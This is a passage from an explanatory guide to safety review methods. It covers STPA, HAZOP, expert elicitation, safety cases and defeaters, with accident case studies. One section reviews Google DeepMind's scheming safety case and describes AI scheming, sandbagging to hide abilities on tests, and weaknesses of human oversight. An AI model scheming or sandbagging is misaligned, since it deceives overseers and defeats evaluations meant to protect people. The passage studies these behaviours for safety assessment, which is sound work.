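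An analyst using STPA on the robot first lists the losses that the people concerned want to prevent, such as a death or injury. The analyst then lists the hazards, which have to describe the whole system rather than one of its parts. For example, "the robot is in a traffic lane when vehicles have right of way" is a hazard. "Brake failure" is a possible cause, and listing it now would narrow the search. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with no more than seven to ten hazards. They also suggest leaving out the word "unsafe", because it doesn't specify the danger.

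The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The company's managers are at the top and set rules for the remote operators. The operators send commands to the robot's driving software, which controls the motors and brakes. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback, such as the video an operator sees. Each controller also has a *process model*, its internal picture of what is going on, which can be wrong.

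In the third step the analyst asks when each command would be unsafe, which can happen in four ways. Suppose the operator can send an override that makes the robot drive on when its software has stopped it for something harmless, such as a plastic bag.

| How a command can be unsafe | The override |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it | The robot stands in the lane in front of a bag, and the lights are about to change |
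| Somebody gives it | A van is approaching |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator sends it after a gap in the traffic has closed |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | It stays on after the robot has passed the bag, so the software ignores the next obstacle too |

Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. They serve much the same purpose as the risk pathways in reviews of AI developers such as Google DeepMind. One unsafe command is the override that an operator sends while a van is approaching. The operator's screen shows the view straight ahead, because the designers expected her to judge objects in the robot's path. She sees a bag and presses the button, believing that the robot will still stop for traffic. But the software ignores all stop signals while the override is on, because its designers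 expected the operator to check for traffic. The van comes from the side, where her screen doesn't show it, and the software doesn't stop the robot.

In that scenario, the camera, radio link, detector and override all meet their specifications, and the operator follows her training. A HAZOP team might still find the problem if somebody thought to ask about it, but the guide words don't particularly prompt that question, because the override works as intended. An analyst using STPA finds the problem by examining the assumptions each controller acts on and where they come from. The scenario also shows the remedy, which is to have the override cancel the stop for one named object and leave the response to moving vehicles switched on.

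Investigators can use the same diagram after an accident, in a counterpart method called CAST. The diagram also works for software that doesn't control a physical machine. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies this approach to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk classification system and the government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that the model of the controlled process should have included what a wrong classification does to a family. An analyst who had drawn that feedback arrow would have seen that no information about those effects was coming back.

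Thomas estimates that proper training in STPA takes about 40 hours of hands-on work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method run a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat. It says that someone who already works in system safety could prepare for the pilot within a few weeks.

### Which method finds more

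Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, analysts using STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some tests, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. Blind tests like these are about the strongest evidence available in this field, but Leveson and Thomas developed the method and teach it. Teikari, who reviewed STPA and three traditional methods for use in nuclear control systems, also reports cases where STPA revealed faults that the traditional methods had missed.

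*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes a trial with mining engineers that had more mixed results. Eight or nine practitioners tried four methods at each of three one-day workshops, which covered driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal face and a remotely controlled processing plant. They found simple hazard identification easy to use and the most useful for spotting threats. In this method, a group lists unwanted events with their causes and consequences. The method with the highest overall rating was SAfER, which examines the strategies people might use in a given situation, including guessing and copying a colleague. The researchers concluded that no single method was enough.

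Each method got 75 minutes in the workshops, and STPA always came last in the schedule, in mid-afternoon. People who had learned it an hour earlier were unlikely to show what it can do, so the trial is better evidence of what ordinary practitioners manage at their first attempt, which is still useful to know for a three-week review.

STPA can also give inconsistent results, which a count of hazards does not show. When the same analyst applies it twice to one system, the two sets of results agree only weakly to moderately, and the same is true of similar methods. The robot panel would do better to split up than to argue about which method is best. Two reviewers could run a HAZOP on the robot's functions while two others use STPA on the links between robot, operator and company. Reviewers who start with different parts of the problem are less likely to miss the same hazards.

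### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models can fill in a HAZOP table in seconds, and developers already use them for this. In an early study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT carry out STPA on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system. They judged that ChatGPT might be too unreliable without human intervention.

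Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, went further and had four models do a whole HAZOP from one diagram of a chemical process. Every model's worksheet scored above 86% on a standard measure of similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. For a reviewer, the important finding is that a worksheet can closely resemble an expert's while most of its scenarios are wrong. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old by now, and the cheapest cost about one US cent per worksheet.

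*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent trial, collected 3,000 hazard cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. Certified engineers had described each hazard and rated it under the car industry's standard, ISO 26262. The rating combines how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and how easily they could avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts these three factors into a level from A to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

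Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then attempted the same task on 1,000 test cases. Most scores for naming who was at risk were above 0.9 out of 1, but the best score for describing how the accident would unfold in the given situation was about 0.2. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores to missing context such as bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility. The reference answers may also be partly at fault. In one example, the engineers' description mentions a downhill road, while the scenario as printed mentions only an urban one.

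The risk ratings were worse. Wu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, and the best model reached 0.261. A few fixed rules, such as "assume the worst injury if a pedestrian is involved", scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the ratings more dangerous, raising the share of level A to C hazards wrongly rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what a panel could get today, but the ratings may still be worse than the prose.

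Better tool design can remove some of the weakness. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool in which ordinary software creates four blanks for every command, one for each way the command can be unsafe. The model has to fill each blank or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot leave one out without explanation. With models from five vendors, the tool produced 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Tetteh and colleagues also ran STPA on the tool itself and found hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A reviewer who receives a machine-made hazard list should ask which model and version produced it, from what description, and who checked the entries.

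*The Competence Shadow* (2026) also warns that help from AI may leave gaps engineers do not notice. A reviewer who reads a model's forty fluently written hazards before listing her own is in the same position as the junior colleague who has just listened to the braking specialist. The panel can avoid this by running the model only after everyone has handed in a list. It should also rate the risks itself.

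### How many hazards are still missing

The overlap between separate lists also gives a rough idea of how many hazards everyone missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and mark some, put them back, and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch was about half of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 hazards and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which is half. If she is just as good at finding the hazards that he missed, then her 10 are half of all the hazards there are, so the total is about 20. In general, with n₁ and n₂ hazards on the two lists and m on both, the estimate is

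N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different hazards, which leaves about 4 still to be found. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 19.4, with a 95% range that reaches about 25, so as many as nine hazards could be missing.

More seriously, the calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The robot might really have 30 hazards, 10 of them involving radio interference, which neither reviewer knows anything about. If the first reviewer finds 60% of the other 20 and the second finds 50%, the expected result is lists of 12 and 10 with 6 in common, as before, and the formula again gives 20. It counts only hazards that these reviewers had some chance of finding. Obvious hazards also make the estimate too low, though by less, because everybody lists them and the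 overlap grows. Lionel Briand and colleagues tested such formulas on software inspections in 2000, found that the estimates were generally too low, and advised against relying on them with fewer than four inspectors.

Sloppy matching has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. If two of the six shared hazards are worded so differently that nobody spots the match, the overlap falls to four and the estimate rises to 30, with 12 apparently missing. Tetteh and colleagues had this problem when they compared the output of different models. Their first version matched items by label and showed total disagreement, because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Someone who knows the system should do the matching by hand.

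If the formula suggests that a third of the hazards are missing, the panel should keep looking, preferably with a new member who has a different background. A result suggesting that few are missing deserves much less weight. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems with learned components, in which the developer has to support the claim that "hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios". Agreement between two reviewers with the same training does little to support that claim, and neither does agreement between two language models that learned from much the same text.

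### Getting probabilities from experts

STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and want designers to prevent an unsafe command however unlikely it seems. But the robot company cannot fix all sixteen hazards by March, so it has to choose which to fix first, and the town wants to know how often a robot will be standing in traffic. If there is no past data to calculate likelihoods from, the panel has to ask experts for estimates.

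The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts influence one another without meeting. Each expert sends the organiser an estimate and the reasons for it. The organiser returns a summary without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. Suppose five experts estimate how often a robot stops in a traffic lane per 10,000 crossings, and their answers are 0.1, 1, 2, 5 and 50. The expert who answered 50 explains that puddles look like holes to this type of sensor and that the town is rainy. In the second round the estimates are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 40, which raises the median from 2 to 6. In a meeting, the group might have persuaded that expert to lower the estimate before hearing the reasons for it.

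Estimates also converge when people drift towards the middle, so final agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi groups in 1999. The groups did better than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured group methods.

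Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, designed a method that gives more influence to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser mixes in questions whose answers she knows and the experts do not, such as how many of last year's crossings in another town needed remote help. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert judges her uncertainty well, the true values should fall into the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

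The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With N questions, observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the organiser calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and looks the result up in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. She multiplies the accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and drops anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off, here 0.05. The table shows three reviewers after ten questions.

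| Reviewer | True values in each band | Accuracy | Information | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% |

Reviewer C gave narrow, confident ranges, and the true value fell outside them six times out of ten. The organiser now wants to know whether the robots will stop in a traffic lane more than once in 10,000 crossings. A's range implies a probability of 50%, B's implies 5% and C's implies 95%. The plain average is 50%. Cooke's method gives A a weight of 0.59, B 0.41 and C zero, so the weighted average is 0.59 × 50% + 0.41 × 5%, or about 32%.

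Researchers have long argued over whether performance weighting improves on a plain average. It nearly always does on the questions used to set the weights, but that proves little. Abigail Colson and Cooke therefore re-examined 33 studies in 2017, setting the weights on 80% of the questions with known answers and testing them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies accuracy by information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did better on accuracy alone.

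This drawback matters for a safety panel because a range that is too narrow is the mistake most likely to get someone hurt. The panel could calculate the answer both ways and plan for the worse one. The method also needs questions with known answers that resemble the unknown one, and there may be none for a robot with a newly trained detector. In that case, the panel can only record a wide range and name the measurement from the first weeks of operation that would narrow it.

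## Testing the developer's safety argument

The five reviewers now have their own list of hazards. The company that makes the delivery robots has a safety case, which may be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much text may comment on its presentation and never reach the reasoning. They will do better if they first outline the argument.

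### A safety case in miniature

A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a record of something observed, such as a test result. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Together they form what engineers call the claims-argument-evidence structure, usually drawn as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

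Cut down to one hazard, the robot's tree looks like this:

- Top claim: version 3 of the robot, on the town's twelve approved crossings, does not set off when a vehicle is less than eight seconds away.
- Sensor claim: the sensors detect every vehicle at least eight seconds before it reaches the crossing. The evidence is a report on 2,000 trial crossings.
- Software claim: the software never starts a crossing while the sensors report a vehicle that close. The evidence is a code review and a set of simulator runs.
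- Side claim: the robot has no other way of entering the road. The evidence is the company's hazard analysis.

The argument is that the top claim must be true if the sensors see the vehicle, the software waits for it and nothing else can move the robot. The last condition is a side claim, and side claims are easy to leave out. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from their published templates to save space, but warn that a real safety case has to spell them out. Here the side claim is false, because the remote operator's override, which the panel examined with STPA, can also send the robot into the road. The top claim can therefore fail even when the sensors and software work perfectly.

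### Scope first, then logic

Before testing the argument, a reviewer should establish what the top claim covers and which decision depends on it. The robot's claim covers only version 3 and twelve crossings, so the safety case would not support a decision by the town to allow robots on every street for two years, however good the tests are. The words "does not set off" also need a numerical limit, because read literally they mean never.

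To check the logic, the reviewer assumes for the moment that all the evidence is sound and asks whether the conclusion follows. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set out a framework of that name for building and examining safety cases. They want each step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Where the developer cannot make a step deductive, the case should mark the gap openly. Any doubt then has to be about a particular claim rather than an unstated gap between claims.

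In most safety arguments, the developer claims roughly that it searched for hazards adequately and dealt with each one it found, so all the hazards are under control. Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that a hazard nobody found would refute this conclusion. The developer can make the step deductive by claiming to have found every hazard, but that only moves the uncertainty into a claim nobody can prove. Graydon is right, but stating that claim still helps a reviewer, who then knows which sentence to challenge.

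### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a video of the robot setting off in front of a van. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the company ran all 2,000 trial crossings in daylight, the sensors may still work at dusk, but the trials give little evidence that they do. More testing might resolve that doubt, but the company would have to change the robot or the claim in response to the video.

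The reviewer goes through the tree claim by claim and writes down every defeater. The developer can then show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the safety case to remove it, or accept it as a *residual doubt*, a known risk that someone has agreed to tolerate.

The third option, accepting a residual doubt, needs scrutiny. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through an example about criminals using AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the example is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, and the original safety case left open a defeater against the evidence for this claim. For illustration, the paper assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only how quickly monitoring detects an attack, not whether it does. This assumption is harmless in an exercise, but in a real review the developer would have to demonstrate it. The framework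 also leaves practitioners to decide how much doubt is too much, so a reviewer should ask who accepted each residual doubt and on what grounds.

### What a passed test is worth

Developers tend to present evidence by saying how well it fits their claim. A reviewer also has to ask how well it would fit if the claim were false. The *likelihood ratio* compares the two:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

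Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident in the sensor claim, and the company reports that the robot has passed a track test. A robot with good sensors passes this test 95% of the time, while one with poor sensors passes 50% of the time because most of the test vehicles are large and easy to see. A pass is therefore 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 times as likely if the sensors are good. The reviewer's odds were 1 to 1 before the test, so they are now 1.9 to 1, which is a confidence of 1.9 / 2.9, or about 66%.

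That gain is small, even though good robots nearly always pass the test, because poor robots pass it half the time. If poor robots passed only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 19 and a pass would raise confidence from 50% to 95%. Failing the original test would have changed the reviewer's confidence much more than passing it. The ratio for a failure is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, which cuts confidence from 50% to about 9%.

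Bloomfield and Rushby trace this way of weighing evidence to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good used the logarithm of the ratio so that the weights of independent results could be added. Five independent passes of the robot's track test would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 96%. Passing near-copies of the same test would add little to the first pass, because a robot whose sensors happen to suit that test will pass every copy.

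Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise against putting numbers on these judgements and prefer "low", "medium" and "high". Asking the question is often enough. They give the example of a report that a system "passed N tests". An unreliable system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the claim should be that it met N demands in a row without failing and had no other failures. In another of their examples, the developers had checked their method of judging test results only against the previous version of the system, and the requirements had changed a little since then. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the check is worth nothing without more information about the changes.

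Doubts about individual claims also add up. If every step in the argument is deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim at the bottom. At 95% confidence per claim, three claims give 86% confidence in the top claim, and twenty give only 36%. Reviewers should treat such figures as rough guides at best. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, which found that all of them could produce implausible answers.

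### Arguing the other side

The last step is to build a *countercase*, the best available argument that the top claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the job to a separate team. That team has an advantage because it needs only one strong defeater, while the developer has to deal with all of them. But a team that starts from scratch may attack things the safety case never relied on. It helps to start from the developer's own tree, challenge each claim, and look for the one whose failure would do the most damage, which for the robot is the side claim.

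### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The top claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if its goals were wrong. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or both, because the model had done poorly on tests of them.

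Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the team had little other contact with the company and far less access than METR had to Anthropic. The team thought the case was unusually open about its structure and weaknesses, but almost immediately had difficulty with its scope.

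DeepMind's summary of the model's properties cites the safety case, but the review team could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on deployment or whether it was exploratory research. The team listed fourteen purposes it might have had, then judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. That standard is severe if DeepMind intended the safety case only as research.

The safety case also did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity, and had left the threshold to society. The team replied that society has not agreed on a threshold, so a developer has to define the term. To proceed, the team defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

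It was also unclear where the model would run. DeepMind said that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and is responsible for Search, Android and Chrome. The possible damage differs greatly between the two, and so does the strength of evidence a reviewer should demand.

The team also had no *system model*, a description of the parts that make up the system and how they interact. An AI model used in a company comes with instructions, memory, tools, monitoring software and people who approve its actions. The team drew up a system model with eleven components and found that DeepMind's tests examined only one of them, the language model. The safety case was also meant to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but it relied on the absence of certain abilities,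 some of which DeepMind would be working to improve during that time.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's argument depended on the claim that only an exceptionally stealthy model could do severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need extraordinary stealth to do so. It labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of analogy.

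They answered by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody in either company was hiding anything, and each accident required only access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks.

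The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the team had set as the threshold for severe harm, so by the team's own definition the loss does not refute DeepMind's claim. DeepMind could also reply that it meant deliberate sabotage and that both cases were honest mistakes. That reply is only partly convincing, because the claim as written did not exclude accidents, and checks that miss an honest mistake may also miss sabotage.

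### Weak tests and three countercases

The team rated how well the test results supported each claim, using a verbal scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

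One problem was that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on a single pattern, so the team counted only about three distinct tests. With the robot's likelihood ratio of 1.9 for each result, eleven independent results would raise 50% confidence to 99.9%, while three would raise it to 87%.

Another was *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model with dangerous abilities would hide them, it would fail these tests about as often as a model without them. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the failures would be almost no evidence that the model lacked those abilities. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out.

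The team built three countercases. In the first, they argued that the tests could not establish what DeepMind used them to show. In the second, they challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had barely described this oversight, and fatigue, time pressure and too much trust in machines weaken it. In the third, they argued that product tests are never enough by themselves, because other safety-critical industries also require assurance about how a company controls changes, trains its staff and resists commercial pressure. The team was trying to show only that DeepMind had not yet justified its conclusion, not that the model would cause harm.

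### Which steps earned their time

Barrett and colleagues learned a lot from the step that took the least effort, in which each team member read the safety case alone and noted doubts before any structured work. Their pooled notes already contained many of the later findings, and everyone could see that the case was incomplete. The more experienced members found more. The structured work that followed turned suspicions into findings tied to particular claims, which a developer can answer, but the team also lost some good points. For example, members noted early on that the case addressed only whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to, but nobody developed this further. A review team should keep its first notes and go back to them before it finishes.

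The team also valued working out for themselves how the system could cause harm. Some of the routes they identified required neither stealth nor situational awareness. For example, an employee might give an AI agent far more access than its task needs. This work took time, and the team spent part of it supplying material that DeepMind had not published. They write that with closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing.

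Formally weighing the evidence worked less well. The two team members who tried it valued the exercise for making them look at the evidence from several angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". They published no numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They recommend the exercise only if time permits. The team did not attempt to set an overall confidence level because too many defeaters were still open for it to mean much.

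Barrett and colleagues conclude that Assurance 2.0 helped them find important problems. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, and no second team reviewed the same case without it. Six capable people with four person-months might have found much the same problems using another method or no particular method. The findings don't depend on whether Assurance 2.0 helped, because anyone can check them against DeepMind's text.

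### Does a safety case invite bias?

A safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, and the people who write it usually want the system approved. This invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. The inquiry into the Nimrod crash found that people involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some thirty years.

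Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the danger is real. They think outside reviewers are a good defence, but these reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. So they want developers to search for defeaters throughout, record them in the case, and ask whether each piece of evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Barrett and colleagues, borrowing from Leveson, add that outside reviewers should set out to prove that the system is *not* safe to deploy.

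The DeepMind review partly tests this reply. DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the review team's published list, so developers can evidently find many of the flaws in their own argument if they look. But DeepMind left those ten unresolved, without estimating the risk or explaining why it was acceptable, and still expected the case to hold for the near future. The outside reviewers, not DeepMind, said that this made the case incomplete.

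A list of defeaters can also become a way of looking thorough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes how some engineers measure confidence by counting resolved defeaters. A developer that has resolved one defeater out of two writes 1|2. If it adds ten trivial defeaters and resolves them all, the score becomes 11|12, which looks far better even though the serious problem remains.

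Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defeater Cards* that poor records make it easier to game an audit in this way. From 46 papers they derived sixteen things a record should contain, including who raised the defeater, which version of the system it concerns, any reason for dismissing it, what risk remains and what would reopen the question. They have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet studied how other people use them. Many published safety cases have no such records. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers, often found partial safety cases that did not mention defeaters, and ended up with six usable safety arguments.

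Listing defeaters explicitly probably does less to correct the author's bias than to expose it to other people. The list is still useful, provided someone else can see it.

### How reliably people find flawed arguments

There is little experimental evidence on expert review of safety arguments. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two of their group read three real safety cases and independently mark every piece of faulty reasoning. In the case for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, one reader marked 15 flaws and the other marked 18. Only four of the 29 different flaws they found appeared on both lists.

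The overlap formula for missing hazards would give a total of about 68 flaws, but that estimate means little here because the case repeated one faulty inference many times, and one reader marked every instance while the other stopped after the first few. All four flaws that both readers marked were of this kind. Among the other flaws, one reader marked ten and the other marked three, with none in common. Each reader complained of ambiguous language in two places, with no overlap.

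One reader found no flaws in a Swiss safety case for storing radioactive waste. The other found three, but the two later agreed that one of these was sound reasoning. Both readers caught a larger error in a third case, where the argument that European airspace was safe rested on each region being safe and left out what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft to the next.

Two readers are too few to estimate a success rate, and nobody knew how many flaws the documents contained. A better experiment would plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many each reviewer finds. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on one reader. The reader with more background in logic found a wider variety of flaws, which suggests that training helps. Greenwell and colleagues also compiled a list of 33 common fallacies for reviewers to check against.

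Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed more formal notation for safety arguments and found none that backed a claimed benefit with substantial evidence. He worries that formal logic prevents the managers and operators who most need to follow the argument from understanding it.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues had four language models review four safety and other assurance cases, including those for an infusion pump and a self-driving system. They varied the instructions and the review criteria and ran everything five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then graded the results.

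Reviews were much more informative when the request included step-by-step instructions and a worked example. On a scale from 1 (most informative) to 5 (least), they averaged between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with between 2.7 and 3.7 for a bare request. The suggested repairs improved less. When the task was to criticise the argument, their usefulness still averaged 3 or worse on a similar scale.

A hurried reader could miss the models' errors. The infusion pump case labelled two different claims G3. One had no support and the other had plenty, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence. Models sometimes overlooked claims openly marked as unfinished. They also criticised evidence in outside documents they had not been given.

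The models' average ratings of the four cases looked similar, but their individual ratings hardly matched. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the results ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

All four models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Models can also help by proposing defeaters for people to judge. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 defeaters that AI wrote for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's particle collider from its own beam. Human reviewers scored each defeater 0, 1 or 2 on what the doubt is, where in the argument it applies and why it matters, and gave a 2 only for specific and reasonable answers. One defeater is that a claim relies entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses.

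The robot panel could apply the same three questions to its own doubts, whether a person or a machine wrote them. "The sensors may be unreliable" would score badly. The company would have to answer a more specific doubt, such as "The sensor claim rests on 2,000 crossings in daylight, and the robots will work until ten at night."

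## Judging whether a review can be relied on

The panel reviewing the robots has given the town council a forty-page report that recommends approval with conditions. No councillor can check the sensor analysis. But many reviews fail for reasons a lay reader can discover, because the reasons concern what the reviewers saw and what happened to their findings.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
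| Did the reviewers see the final design? | They examined version 3.2, and the robots will run version 3.2 | The company has rewritten the override since they left |
| Could they stop or delay the launch? | The company postponed it by five weeks to measure how fast the robots recognise cyclists at dusk | The company had announced the date before the review began |
| Did someone close each finding with evidence? | The reviewer who raised the dusk problem has checked the measurements | The entry for it reads "closed, team briefed" |
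| Did the reviewers record dissent? | One of them wanted a lower speed limit, and readers can see her reasons and the company's answer | Five specialists agree about everything |

The panel's power to delay is hard to judge from a contract, which can grant a veto that nobody would dare to use. The council could ask for one example of something the company did reluctantly at the panel's request. If there is none, either the robot was already very good or the panel had no influence.

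These questions matter however independent the reviewers are, because someone from a separate organisation can still sign a document without reading it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Engineers had created the danger in stages by fitting the first duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

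The safety case took from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as the independent adviser. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. The ministry's team later closed H73 by rating it "tolerable", without evidence and on grounds he calls manifestly inadequate.

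QinetiQ was supposed to catch problems in BAE's work, but it had never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports.

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft at RAF Kinloss might have produced a better safety case, but Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that none of them took part and very few knew it existed. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which should have prompted everyone involved to re-examine hazard H73.

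BAE said in a statement printed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* that the cause of the crash "will never finally be determined". Most of the wreckage disappeared, so some doubt remains about where the fuel came from. But a reviewer could have identified the hazard without knowing which leak would come first, because fuel could reach a pipe at about 400 degrees in a bay with no fire suppression.

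Haddon-Cave goes further and argues that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He is probably right, but the ministry would also have had to pay for a repair while its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by a fifth.

### How MCAS outgrew its review

The Nimrod's reviewers neglected an old design, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX's design changed while it was under review. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) counts 346 deaths in the two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, a false sensor reading caused the automated function MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

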